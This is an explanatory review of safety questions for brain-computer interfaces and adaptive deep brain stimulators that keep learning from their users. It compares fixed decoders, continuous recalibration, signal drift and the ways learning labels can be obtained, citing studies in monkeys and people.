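# Safety of brain-computer interfaces that keep learning from their users

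## How an interface that learns from brain signals works and how it can cause harm

A brain-computer interface is a device that records brain signals and turns them into commands, stimulation or both. Some let people with paralysis control a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Others treat illness. In deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and an implanted generator sends electrical pulses through them. Newer versions also record brain activity around the electrodes and adjust the strength of the pulses in response.

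The brain signals these devices rely on change over time, so an algorithm that works well now may work badly later. One remedy is to let the device keep learning from its user. This creates a safety problem that most medical software does not have, because the device's output affects the signals it records next, which engineers call a closed loop. A program that reads X-rays can learn without affecting the patient's bones, but when a brain-computer interface changes its behaviour, the brain it is learning from changes too.

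### From electrode to feedback

Suppose a person with a paralysed arm tries to move a cursor to the right. *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* (Carmena, 2013) divides the process that follows into sensing, estimation, control of the cursor or limb, and feedback.

Electrodes pick up small voltages, which the device reduces to features, numbers that each summarise a short stretch of recording. For electrodes inside the cortex (the brain's outer layer), a feature may be the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts how often nearby neurons fired. For electrodes on the brain's surface, it is often the strength of activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which tracks local firing, according to *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech interfaces (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026).

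Estimation is the job of the decoder, the algorithm that turns recorded signals into an intended movement, word or command. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $W$ a table of weights, $b$ a constant offset and $\hat{y}$ the decoder's estimate, in this case the cursor's speed and direction. To fit the weights, engineers collect examples in which they know or can guess the person's intended movement $y$. They then choose the weights that minimise $\|y - Wx\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$ (ignoring the offset). The first term penalises wrong estimates, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps the decoder from relying too heavily on a few noisy channels when data are scarce. Speech decoders are usually neural networks with far more parameters. Many of them estimate a sequence of speech sounds and pass it to a language model, which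 picks the most likely words.

The person sees where the cursor goes and responds, so the decoder's output affects the brain signals it receives next. Suppose one electrode records 30 threshold crossings when the person intends to move right, and the decoder multiplies that count by a weight of 0.2 to get a rightward speed of 6 units. If scar tissue later cuts the count to 15, the same intention produces a speed of only 3 units. The person sees the cursor lag and tries harder, which raises the counts again, perhaps on other electrodes as well. A decoder that learns from this session is using data that its own error helped to produce.

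In *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) find that deep brain stimulators, movement interfaces and speech interfaces all use the same chain of sensing, decoding and output. They also warn that much of the evidence on movement and speech comes from single participants or very small groups, so the published accuracy figures are better read as proof that an interface can work than as a prediction of how well it will work for the next user.

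### Where the sensors sit

| Recording site | What the sensors pick up | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) | Blurred activity of large areas, through the skull | No surgery | Weak signal, easily swamped by eye and muscle activity |
| Brain surface (electrocorticography) | Activity of the population of neurons under each contact | Broad coverage with less tissue penetration | Surgery; no view of single neurons |
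| Within the cortex (microelectrode arrays) | Firing of single neurons and small groups | Finest detail | Penetrates tissue, which reacts; signals can fade |
| Deep electrodes | Local field potentials: the summed electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode | In deep brain stimulation, one lead can both record and stimulate | Surgery; few contacts |
| Wrist or forearm (electromyography, EMG) | Electrical activity of muscles | No surgery; wearable | Needs some remaining muscle activity |

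There are also hybrids, such as electrodes that surgeons thread through a blood vessel to rest near the cortex. Muscle-reading wearables are not strictly brain-computer interfaces, because they read the brain's commands only after these reach a muscle. They are relevant here because they otherwise work the same way. A decoder turns features of the signal into an output that the wearer sees, and it may keep learning from the wearer.

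The weaker the brain signal, the more an interface's output can come from other sources, such as artefacts or a language model. Artefacts are recorded signals that do not come from the brain activity of interest, such as those from a heartbeat or a clenched jaw, and they are very common in scalp recordings. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that claims to read unrestricted text from scalp recordings remain in dispute, partly because the language model may be supplying much of the text.

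### Two loops

In a control loop, the person gets feedback through their senses. They see a cursor or a line of text, or hear a synthetic voice, notice that it is wrong and adjust. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe how people using speech interfaces may alter their timing, exaggerate whatever the decoder picks up well, or switch between trying to articulate a word and imagining its sound. Delays of even a few hundred milliseconds can disrupt the flow of speech.

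In a stimulation loop, the device acts on the brain directly. Parkinson's disease is the clearest example. Brain rhythms at roughly 13 to 30 Hz tend to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff, and both medication and effective stimulation weaken them. The strength of these rhythms, called beta power, can therefore serve as a running estimate of how the patient is doing. When the device measures high beta power, it raises the current, which lowers beta power, and then it measures again. Deep brain stimulation whose strength follows a recorded signal in this way is called adaptive deep brain stimulation.

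The two loops differ in how easily the user can catch a mistake. A user can see a cursor veer left within a second and steer against it. A patient with a stimulator instead notices stiffness, slurred speech or involuntary movement, any of which might equally come from the disease or the last dose of medication. Some devices run both loops at once. Mavrych and colleagues describe interfaces that decode movement from one part of the cortex while stimulating another part to restore a sense of touch.

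### Three things called "adaptive"

*Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* notes in its account of deep brain stimulation that clinicians often use "closed-loop" and "adaptive" interchangeably. This is harmless in the clinic but confuses arguments about safety, because "adaptive" can refer to three different arrangements.

A device can respond to a signal by following a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating up and down without learning anything. In February 2025, the American device maker Medtronic (2025) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the best-known brain system of this kind. According to Medtronic's product literature, the system raises or lowers stimulation when the patient's brain signal leaves a range set by a clinician. The rule stays the same until a clinician changes it.

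A decoder can also be recalibrated, meaning it is refitted to newer data from the same person. In the early animal experiments that Carmena describes, researchers trained a new decoder at the start of every session. The decoder does not change between refits, so someone can test it before the user depends on it.

An interface that learns continuously updates its decoder repeatedly, using data gathered in ordinary use. Carmena's group built an early version, SmoothBatch, which estimates where the user is trying to move and updates the decoder every one to two minutes while the user is still moving.

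The FDA's glossary of digital health terms distinguishes models that learn from "locked" models, which have no process for changing their behaviour. After a learning model changes, it may give a different output for the same input. One could therefore test a device by replaying Monday's recording to it on Friday, from the same starting settings. A device with a fixed rule will respond as it did on Monday, even if it has adjusted stimulation many times since, while a device that learns continuously may respond differently. The glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for a model that learns, but the adaptive stimulation that the FDA approved in 2025 does not learn.

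Much approved adaptive stimulation is reactive in this way and does not learn. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) distinguish fixed thresholds from models that learn or update. They note that current clinical systems for responsive neurostimulation, an epilepsy treatment in which an implant detects abnormal activity and stimulates in reply, are not self-learning. In *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) nonetheless list both the epilepsy implant and Medtronic's stimulator as "adaptive", which is normal usage but could easily mislead a reader into thinking that these devices learn. Reinforcement learning for deep brain stimulation, in which an algorithm would find its own stimulation policy by trial and error, is still largely limited to animal work and simulation, according to Zahran and colleagues. The NIH BRAIN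 Initiative, the US government programme that funded much of the early research, mentions continuous learning in *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, but only as the goal of a study still under way.

More than 40,000 people worldwide already had implants on which clinicians could switch on Medtronic's adaptive software wirelessly, according to Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson's aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals*. Because this software reacts without rewriting its own rule, any safety record those patients build up will provide little evidence about devices that do rewrite theirs.

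### Why the signals drift

Drift is gradual change in the recorded signals, or in their relation to what the person intends. Some drift starts at the electrode, because the brain moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath and a stiff implant does not move with it. Malga and Scholp (2026) explain in *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* that this movement shifts the electrode relative to the neurons around it and can crack coatings and wires over time. The movement also contributes to inflammation. Scar-like tissue grows around the electrode and insulates it, which weakens the signal. The device also loses neurons it used to record, as they die, move out of range or become impossible to tell apart from the background.

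Other causes come from the user, whose brain activity changes as they learn, get tired, take medication, lose or regain motivation, and try new mental strategies. Khajehnejad and colleagues add that brain activity can change substantially even while the behaviour it produces stays the same.

These causes call for different responses, which is a large part of why automatic updating is risky. If scar tissue has permanently weakened a channel, the decoder should be refitted. If the user is merely tired, a refit suits the decoder to a tired brain and may be wrong again by morning. Both can appear in the recording as the same fall in signal. With a stimulator, it is even harder to tell which changes the device should respond to, because it is meant to follow the effect of medication on beta power, but its thresholds should perhaps ignore a slow trend over several days.

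A brain-computer interface also causes some of its own data drift, which ordinary medical software does not. The user changes strategy in response to the decoder, and the next update must then adapt to the new strategy. The FDA glossary's examples of data drift are changes in patient populations, disease trends and medical practice, all of which happen outside the software.

### Four kinds of harm

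The most obvious harm is losing the ability to communicate or act. Mavrych and colleagues report that a speech implant reached 97.5% word accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words in one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, and stayed in use for more than eight months. Someone who has come to rely on such a device may lose their easiest way of telling anyone that it has stopped working. It is therefore important for the device to have a fallback, a known safe setting it returns to when adaptation fails.

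A device can also issue a command that its user did not intend. The harm depends on what the command controls. A stray click is a nuisance, but a stray movement of a robotic arm near someone's face could injure them. In speech devices, fluent errors are more dangerous than garbled ones because a listener who hears a garbled word will ask again, but may accept a plausible sentence that the speaker never meant. A language model tends to turn garbled errors into fluent ones. Speech devices may also output words that the person was only thinking, so Khajehnejad and colleagues want users to have explicit control over when decoding is active.

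A stimulator can cause harm by delivering too much current or too little. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong in eight patients before the settings of Medtronic's system were right. Too little stimulation brought back motor symptoms during the day, prolonged stiffness in the morning and caused painful muscle contractions at night. Too much worsened dyskinesia, the involuntary writhing movements that treatment itself can cause. Some patients' speech became more slurred. One suspected mechanism is a feedback loop in which dyskinesia creates an artefact in the recording, the device registers it as high beta power and raises the current, and the extra current makes the dyskinesia worse. The clinicians dealt with these problems by adjusting the settings, and six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive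 stimulation, though the study was small and the patients knew which mode they were in. The device followed a fixed rule throughout, so a closed-loop system can cause harm even if it doesn't learn.

Only devices that change can cause the last kind of harm. Using a brain-computer interface is a skill tied to a particular mapping from brain activity to output. Carmena reports that monkeys who practised with stable recordings and an unchanging decoder built up something like a motor memory, which they recalled readily from one day to the next. When researchers retrained the decoder every day, performance on harder tasks varied and the skill did not consolidate. An update can therefore improve the decoder by the engineer's measure and still leave the user worse off, because the user learned the skill on the old mapping. This harm is the hardest of the four to spot because every individual output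 may be correct.

### Four positions on safety

The proposals for making these devices safe fall into four positions.

- Keep the decoder fixed once it works, so that the person can master it as a lasting skill.
- Let the decoder keep learning during use, because the signals will drift whatever anyone does; Malga and Scholp consider continuous recalibration essential if these devices are to become part of everyday life.
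- Let the device adapt, but only within limits set by a clinician, as Medtronic does with its minimum and maximum stimulation strengths.
- Approve the changes in advance, through what the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls a predetermined change control plan: a plan, authorised together with the device, that lists the later changes a manufacturer may make without a new application.

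## The case for keeping the decoder fixed while the person learns

The argument for a fixed decoder is that the brain is already good at learning. If the mapping from brain activity to output stays the same, engineers can test it once and the person can practise it until it becomes a skill they trust, but continual changes would make both the test and the practice out of date. Researchers who argue this way mostly accept an occasional recalibration if someone can give a reason for it. They object to a decoder that changes in the background while the user is relying on it.

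### Practising on a mapping that stays still

The main evidence comes from monkeys. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, ran the experiment behind the motor-memory result described earlier. They selected 15 neurons in one macaque and 10 in another that their electrodes could record steadily for days. On the first day, they fitted a linear decoder while each animal moved its arm. They then kept the decoder fixed for up to 19 days while the animal practised steering a cursor to eight targets with its brain activity.

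Accuracy rose day by day, and the neurons' responses became more stable. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of the first monkey's 15 neurons showed no significant change in the direction of movement for which they fired most.

The researchers then swapped in a new decoder trained on the same kind of arm-movement data. Its weights differed only modestly from the old one's, but performance dropped, then recovered when they put the old decoder back. In another test, they scrambled the weights until the decoder could no longer predict arm movements at all. The monkey learned this decoder too, and got about 94% of trials right from the third day on. Keeping the decoder the same seems to matter more than making it match natural arm movements.

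In one of their experiments, a monkey practised with an old and a new decoder side by side. By the fourth day it was skilled with both (99% and 97.5% of trials correct), and learning the new decoder had not disturbed its skill with the old one. If the same is true of people, a device could return to an earlier decoder after a bad update and the user would still know how to use it.

Ganguly and Carmena chose the neurons for their fixed decoder because they were stable. When they removed three of these neurons at random, accuracy fell by more than half. They note that keeping the decoder consistent would matter less if the electrodes picked up an entirely new set of neurons each day.

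Some human evidence points the same way. The news site Inverse quotes the abstract of a study of a paralysed person with electrodes on the brain's surface, whose control got worse when researchers reset the decoder every day. But the decoder that worked better in that study kept adapting and carried its weights over from one day to the next. This suggests that abruptly replacing the decoder caused the decline, and leaves open whether small, gradual changes do any harm.

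### Two racers and a later champion

*The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known human example, which used scalp recordings. The researchers trained two men with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) for a competition in which contestants use their brain signals to control the speed of a video game character. The men sent commands by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. Over several months of training, the researchers recalibrated each man's decoder only twice. They trained candidate replacements after every session but discarded most because they performed about the same as the decoder in use.

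| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Command accuracy, first four racing sessions | 53.8% | 81.9% |
| Command accuracy, last four racing sessions | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| Average race time, first four racing sessions | 139.2 s | 145.9 s |
| Average race time, last four racing sessions | 116.5 s | 117.9 s |

For comparison, perfect control would give a time of 54 seconds, and sending no commands would give 162. The brain patterns for the two imagined movements also became easier to tell apart, and this continued after the last recalibration. The decoder was no longer changing by then, so the later improvement must have come from the men.

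It is hard to say how much of the rest came from leaving the decoder alone. The study had only two participants and no control group, and the researchers also redesigned the game controls at the first man's suggestion, which improved his times. They argue that rival teams serve as a rough comparison, because those teams recalibrated often and finished behind, but this argument relies on a questionnaire that six teams answered. The researchers call their own method "mutual learning" and don't object to updating decoders in principle. They stopped updating theirs because the decoders were already accurate.

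The competition showed that a fixed decoder does not protect against a sudden drop in the user's performance. The first man set the record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round, but a few hours later he took 190 seconds in the final, slower than if he had sent no commands. The brain pattern for imagined hand movement had disappeared from his recording, and the researchers mention stress, attention and motivation as possible reasons. However, a decoder that was learning during the final might have adapted to these atypical signals.

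In *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) worked with a later champion and set a rule that they would recalibrate only if at least two of three conditions were met: the useful features in the recording had moved, accuracy had fallen below 75%, or the user said control had become difficult. They recalibrated four times in the first two months. The user then took a year off and resumed training on the old decoder, which the team adjusted only shortly before the next competition. In practice, a "fixed" decoder would probably be one that is changed rarely, for a recorded reason, and with the user's opinion counting towards the decision.

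### Whether two learners can beat one

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under certain assumptions, a person and a device learning together (co-adaptation) cannot end up better than a person learning alone with a fixed decoder, if the engineers choose that decoder well enough.

Let $x_t$ be what the user intends at time $t$ and $y_t$ the recorded brain activity. The model is

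$$y_t = Ax_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = Fy_t + G\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

The table of numbers $A$ describes how the user turns intentions into brain activity, and the user changes $A$ by learning. The decoder uses its settings, $F$ and $G$, to combine the new recording with the previous estimate. Performance is measured by the average squared difference between $\hat{x}_t$ and $x_t$, written $E(A,F,G)$.

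In co-adaptation, the user improves $A$ for the current decoder, the device improves $F$ and $G$ for the new $A$, and so on in turn. Wherever this process ends, it ends at some combination of $A$, $F$ and $G$. Now suppose that an engineer searches all the combinations in advance, leaving out any that the user could not learn, and finds the best one, $(A^*, F^*, G^*)$. By definition,

$$E(A^*,F^*,G^*) \le E(A,F,G)$$

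for every combination that co-adaptation could reach. The engineer can therefore install $F^*$ and $G^*$ at the start and never touch them again, and the user only has to learn $A^*$.

The inequality is hard to dispute, so the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Brain activity must follow intention linearly, and the decoder must be a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The user must want to minimise squared error, and the engineer must know this and the limits on what the user can learn. The user must also find $A^*$. The model assumes that the statistics of the signal and the noise are constant, so it doesn't account for drift. It also compares only end points, not how long the user would struggle to reach them.

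Merel and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer may not know the user's goal or limits, but they point out that a co-adaptive device has the same problem. They also tested the idea on able-bodied volunteers, whose body movements drove simulated neurons. The volunteers learned to use decoders computed in advance, which beat decoders based on natural movement in nearly all comparisons. The experiment didn't include a co-adaptive decoder, so the claim that co-adaptation cannot do better still rests on the mathematics.

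Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, replied with a proof that drops some of these assumptions. The device no longer knows what the user intends, and the user's goal need not be squared error. In this setting co-adaptation beats a fixed decoder, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t + \ell M_T\sqrt{2T\log\frac{2}{\delta}} < \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

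Here $L_t$ is the user's loss (the penalty for errors) at step $t$ with the co-adaptive decoder, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the smallest loss the user could expect at that step with the fixed decoder. The middle term allows for chance variation. It grows with $\ell$, the most that changing one output can alter the total loss, and with $M_T$, which measures how strongly the outputs depend on earlier ones.

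In words, co-adaptation outperforms the fixed decoder if its errors are lower, by a sufficient margin, than the lowest the user could achieve with that decoder. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, and Rabadi concedes that nobody can generally know $\varepsilon_t$. Rabadi also describes the 2015 result as showing that co-adaptation is at least as good as a fixed decoder, which is roughly the reverse of what Merel and colleagues claim. The two results are compatible because Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder, while Rabadi compares it with whichever fixed decoder the user happens to have.

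I think the more useful reply is the one that questions the user's learning.

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated people steering a cursor with eight signals from their body movements. The simulated users gradually favoured movements that shifted the cursor, but often settled well short of the best match to a static map. The remaining mismatch averaged 40 degrees or more with a static map, whatever the user's learning speed, compared with 11.5 degrees with an adaptive map, which turns towards the movements the user makes most.

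De Santis calls this simulation an empirical proof that co-adaptation is superior, which seems too strong. The adaptive map's updating rule is designed to reduce this kind of mismatch, the simulation did not score performance on any task, and the static map was an ordinary, unoptimised starting map. But the simulation makes it doubtful that a real user will find $A^*$ unaided, and the guarantee behind the case for a fixed decoder holds only if the user finds it.

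### How long fixed decoders have lasted in people

The main objection to a fixed decoder is drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that drift makes frequent recalibration necessary, which leaves users with periods when they cannot use the device at all.

How soon a fixed decoder fails varies widely. Hosman, Pun and colleagues (2023), in *Months-long high-performance fixed LSTM decoder for cursor control*, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from earlier moments, to try to avoid frequent recalibration. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, followed a decoder of this kind in one participant, T11, until it failed. They also analysed a simpler linear decoder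 in another participant, T5.

Two other groups kept decoders unchanged for months by using them for simpler tasks. In *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026) gave a man with tetraplegia control over a powered brace on his hand. *Stable long-term BCI-enabled communication in ALS and locked-in syndrome using LFP signals* describes a spelling device that reads local field potentials.

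| Source | Decoder and task | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun and colleagues, T5 | Linear; cursor | 28 days | Average angle error 39.6° in the first three sessions, 58.8° in the last three |
| Pun and colleagues, T11 | LSTM; cursor | 142 days | Average angle error 26.8° up to day 93, 88.4° from day 100 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | LSTM; up to four hand and arm states | 5 months | Accuracy up to 84.6% |
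| *Stable long-term BCI-enabled communication* | Local field potentials; spelling | Up to 4.5 months | 3.07 and 6.88 correct characters a minute, with no significant loss of performance |

Angle error is the angle between the cursor's direction of movement and the direction of the target. A cursor moving at random would average 90 degrees, so by the end T11's decoder was almost useless. Its software had not changed, and any test of the software would have given the same result as on the first day. This is a serious problem for the idea that engineers can test a fixed decoder once, because the test covers only the algorithm, while the decoder's performance for the user also depends on the brain signals, which had changed.

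T11's decoder may have outlasted T5's because it was trained on more varied data. Its training data came from 18 sessions over 70 days, while T5's came from a single day. But the two participants also had different tasks and recording equipment, so this comparison cannot show whether the training data explains the difference.

These decoders weren't completely fixed either. Their weights stayed the same, but they needed some automatic adjustment to last as long as they did. T11's system continually rescaled each input using the last three minutes of recording, and T5's system corrected for any steady pull on the cursor. Both would still pass the replay test from the previous section, since the same recording and starting settings would produce the same output.

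The design choices that made the other two decoders last also limited them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recorded from 128 electrodes in the motor cortex but used only the ten whose signals were most consistent during training. Other electrodes carried useful information on any given day, but not reliably from one day to the next. Using only ten made the decoder more stable but let the man choose between only a few states, which was enough for him to drink from a cup and feed himself. The 84.6% is also a best figure, not an average. The spelling device was steady but very slow. Local field potentials tend to be more stable than the signals of single neurons, according to Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*.

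### Building in tolerance before use

Engineers can also prepare a decoder for drift before anyone uses it. One way is to train it on months of labelled recordings, which takes a lot of the user's time. In *SPINT*, Le, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to get a similar benefit from a few days of training data.

An ordinary decoder expects the same neurons on the same channels every day. SPINT treats them as an unordered collection and works out afresh what each one is. At the start of a new day, the user makes a few movements or attempted movements while the device records. Nobody has to label what the user intended. A small network converts each neuron's activity during this period into a list of numbers, $E_i$, which serves as the neuron's identity for the day. The decoder adds this to the neuron's recent activity, $X_i$:

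$$Z_i = X_i + E_i$$

The decoder then estimates the movement from a weighted combination of all the $Z_i$, where the weighting depends on the identities and the activity. The order of the neurons makes no difference, so neurons can appear, vanish or switch channels. During training, the engineers hide a random share of the neurons at each step so that the decoder does not learn to depend on any particular group. The trained weights stay fixed during use.

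Le and colleagues tested SPINT on recordings from days that were not in its training data. They scored it by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always predicting the average movement.

| Decoder | Monkey reaching and grasping | Monkey moving its fingers | Person attempting to move a robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network, left fixed | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
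| SPINT | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Recurrent network trained on labelled data from the new days | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Part of SPINT's advantage over the fixed network probably comes from training on several days of data instead of one. SPINT still scores well below a freshly trained network in two of the three tasks. It handles missing neurons better than the monkeys in the 2009 experiment did, and still scored 0.52 in the reaching task with only a fifth of the neurons.

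SPINT's weights never change, so it is fixed for the purposes of software testing, but it may not be fixed for a person learning to use it. The identities it assigns to neurons are new each day, so the same burst of activity from the same neuron could move the cursor slightly differently from one day to the next. Ganguly and Carmena found that modest changes in a decoder's weights were enough to disrupt a practised monkey's performance. Le and colleagues have so far tested SPINT only on existing recordings, in which nobody was watching the output and reacting to it.

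## The case for letting the decoder keep learning during use

Supporters of continuous learning argue first that a person who cannot speak or move should be able to use their device whenever they want, without waiting for a technician or sitting through a calibration session. This is hard to promise with a fixed decoder because the signals drift. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that even decoders built to tolerate drift only postpone the need for recalibration.

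Ordinary recalibration can take a long time. The user stops what they are doing, follows prompts on a screen while the device collects labelled examples, and waits for a new decoder. In the surface-electrode study by Silversmith and colleagues (2021), daily resets made control worse. Physics World reports that after a reset the participant could need hours to master the cursor, and on some days never gained control.

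Needing a specialist also limits how much a person uses the device. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS, known as T15, whose speech interface at first required a research assistant at every session. He had two to four sessions a week and averaged 3.7 hours a day. After the trial's rules changed to let his care partners set up the system, his average rose to 9.5 hours. The rule change did not alter the decoder, but it suggests how much use a person loses when a device depends on visits from experts.

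### How a decoder learns during use

In closed-loop decoder adaptation, the device refits its decoder while the user is controlling the device. Dangi, in *Closed-loop decoder adaptation algorithms for brain-machine interface systems*, explains that data collected beforehand are not enough because a decoder that predicts movements well in a recording does not necessarily give a person good control.

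The best-known early algorithm is SmoothBatch, which Orsborn, Dangi and colleagues (2012), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation on Intermediate Time-Scales Facilitates Rapid BMI Performance Improvements*, tested in one monkey. It repeats four steps every one to two minutes:

1. The monkey steers a cursor towards a target while the device stores its brain activity.
2. For each moment, the device estimates the movement the monkey intended. These estimates are the labels.
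3. The device fits a new decoder to the stored activity and the labels.
4. It blends the new decoder with the old one and uses the blend for the next batch.

For the second step, SmoothBatch uses a simple rule described in *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control*. The label keeps the speed the decoder produced but changes the direction to point straight at the target. Once the cursor is on the target, the label becomes zero, on the assumption that the user wants to stay there.

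The blend in the fourth step is a weighted average:

$$W_{\text{new}} = b\,W_{\text{old}} + (1-b)\,W_{\text{recent}}$$

$W_{\text{old}}$ is the table of weights in use, $W_{\text{recent}}$ is the table fitted to the latest batch, and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old decoder is kept.

Suppose the target is directly to the right of the cursor. One electrode records 25 threshold crossings, and the decoder gives that electrode a weight of 0.16 for rightward speed and 0.12 for upward speed. The cursor moves 4 units right and 3 units up, which is 37 degrees off course, at an overall speed of 5. The label is therefore 5 units right and 0 up, and a decoder fitted to data like this would have weights of 0.20 and 0. With $b = 0.75$, the new weights are

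$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.16 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.17$$

$$\text{up: } 0.75 \times 0.12 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.09$$

The same 25 crossings now move the cursor 4.25 units right and 2.25 up, which is 28 degrees off course. If nothing else changes, eight updates reduce the error to about 4 degrees, which takes 12 minutes at one update every 90 seconds. A smaller $b$ would reduce the error faster, but a single bad batch would then do more damage.

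The example also shows that this kind of label can straighten a cursor that veers but can't show whether the cursor has become too slow, because the label copies the decoder's own speed.

Orsborn and colleagues started a monkey on four kinds of decoder, including some with arbitrary weights. Across 56 tests, its rate of successful reaches rose from 0.018 a minute to more than eight a minute, in 13 minutes on average. This result matters for paralysed users, who cannot make the natural movements that engineers would otherwise use to fit a first decoder.

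SmoothBatch has a drawback when the signals are stable, because it keeps forgetting old data and so never stops making estimation errors. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, derived a bound on its regret, which is the extra error a learning decoder accumulates compared with the best single fixed decoder chosen in hindsight. This bound grows in proportion to the number of movements, $K$. For a method that refits the decoder to all the data so far, the bound grows only in proportion to $\log K$, so the extra error per movement shrinks towards zero. But this comparison assumes that the user's brain activity keeps the same relation to their intentions. If that relation drifts, old data become misleading and forgetting them helps, so the mathematical case for this kind of continuous learning depends on how much the relation drifts.

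Researchers have also tried faster updates. *Exploring time-scales of closed-loop decoder adaptation in brain-machine interfaces* compared batch updates with small continual ones in a monkey. Both raised performance from 20–30% to 80%, and the researchers suggested combining them. In *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (2022), a man with tetraplegia controlled an exoskeleton through electrodes on the surface of his brain. One process decoded his intentions ten times a second, while another updated the decoder every 15 seconds from the latest 150 samples.

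Much of the early work used adaptation only to get started. Orsborn and colleagues stopped the updates once the monkey was doing well, and its performance stayed high. *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* used a SmoothBatch decoder that was trained at the start of each day and then fixed. Carmena warned that a decoder that keeps changing gives the brain a moving target, and suggested a short period of adaptation followed by a long period with a fixed decoder. These experiments are good evidence that a decoder can learn quickly while someone uses it, but they provide much less evidence about whether it should keep learning for months.

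### Where the labels come from

No one can directly observe what a paralysed person intends, so every label depends on an assumption. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend treating labels as design choices that engineers can make well or badly, rather than as the truth.

| Source of information | How the device learns from it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted targets | The screen shows the user where to move or what to write | The user is following the prompt |
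| Inferred targets | The device estimates which target the user was heading for | The user was heading fairly directly for a target the device knows about |
| Sentences corrected by a language model | The model replaces unlikely wording, and the result becomes the label | The likely wording is what the user meant |
| Sentences the user confirms | The user marks a sentence as right or corrects it | The user checks carefully and can operate the controls |
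| Right-or-wrong feedback | The device finds out only whether its output was correct | Something detects errors reliably |
| Alignment without labels | The device transforms new brain activity to resemble older activity | Matching the overall pattern also restores its link to intention |

Prompts give the most reliable labels, but the user has to stop what they are doing and follow instructions on the screen, which is the burden continuous learning is supposed to remove. The other methods try to learn from activity the user has chosen.

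Wilson and colleagues infer the target of a cursor movement with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for working out a hidden sequence, here the user's targets, from noisy observations. Inferring what the user intends is harder with a robotic arm, because an arm can reach the same object with many combinations of joint angles. Merel and colleagues suggest calculating an efficient movement from the arm's current position and using that as the label. The method worked for a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles, but a real user may not want to make the calculated movement.

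For text, a language model can correct the decoder's output without bothering the user, but it can only recognise unlikely wording. T15's interface once produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which is grammatical but which T15 rated only "mostly correct". A language model might well leave that sentence unchanged, and if it then became a training label, the decoder would learn from its own mistake. Asking the user to confirm each sentence avoids this problem, but it adds a small task every time and depends on the user's patience.

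Alignment requires no labels. Signals from different electrodes tend to rise and fall together in regular patterns, and these patterns may survive when individual neurons disappear from the recording. The device computes a transformation that makes today's patterns resemble those from the day it was calibrated, then passes the transformed signals to the original decoder. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* compared three such methods on recordings from several monkeys. One lines up the main patterns of the two days geometrically. The other two use neural networks trained in competition, in which one network transforms the new data and another is trained to distinguish the result from the old data. One of these two, Cycle-GAN, transforms the full recordings instead of a compressed summary, and it performed best overall.

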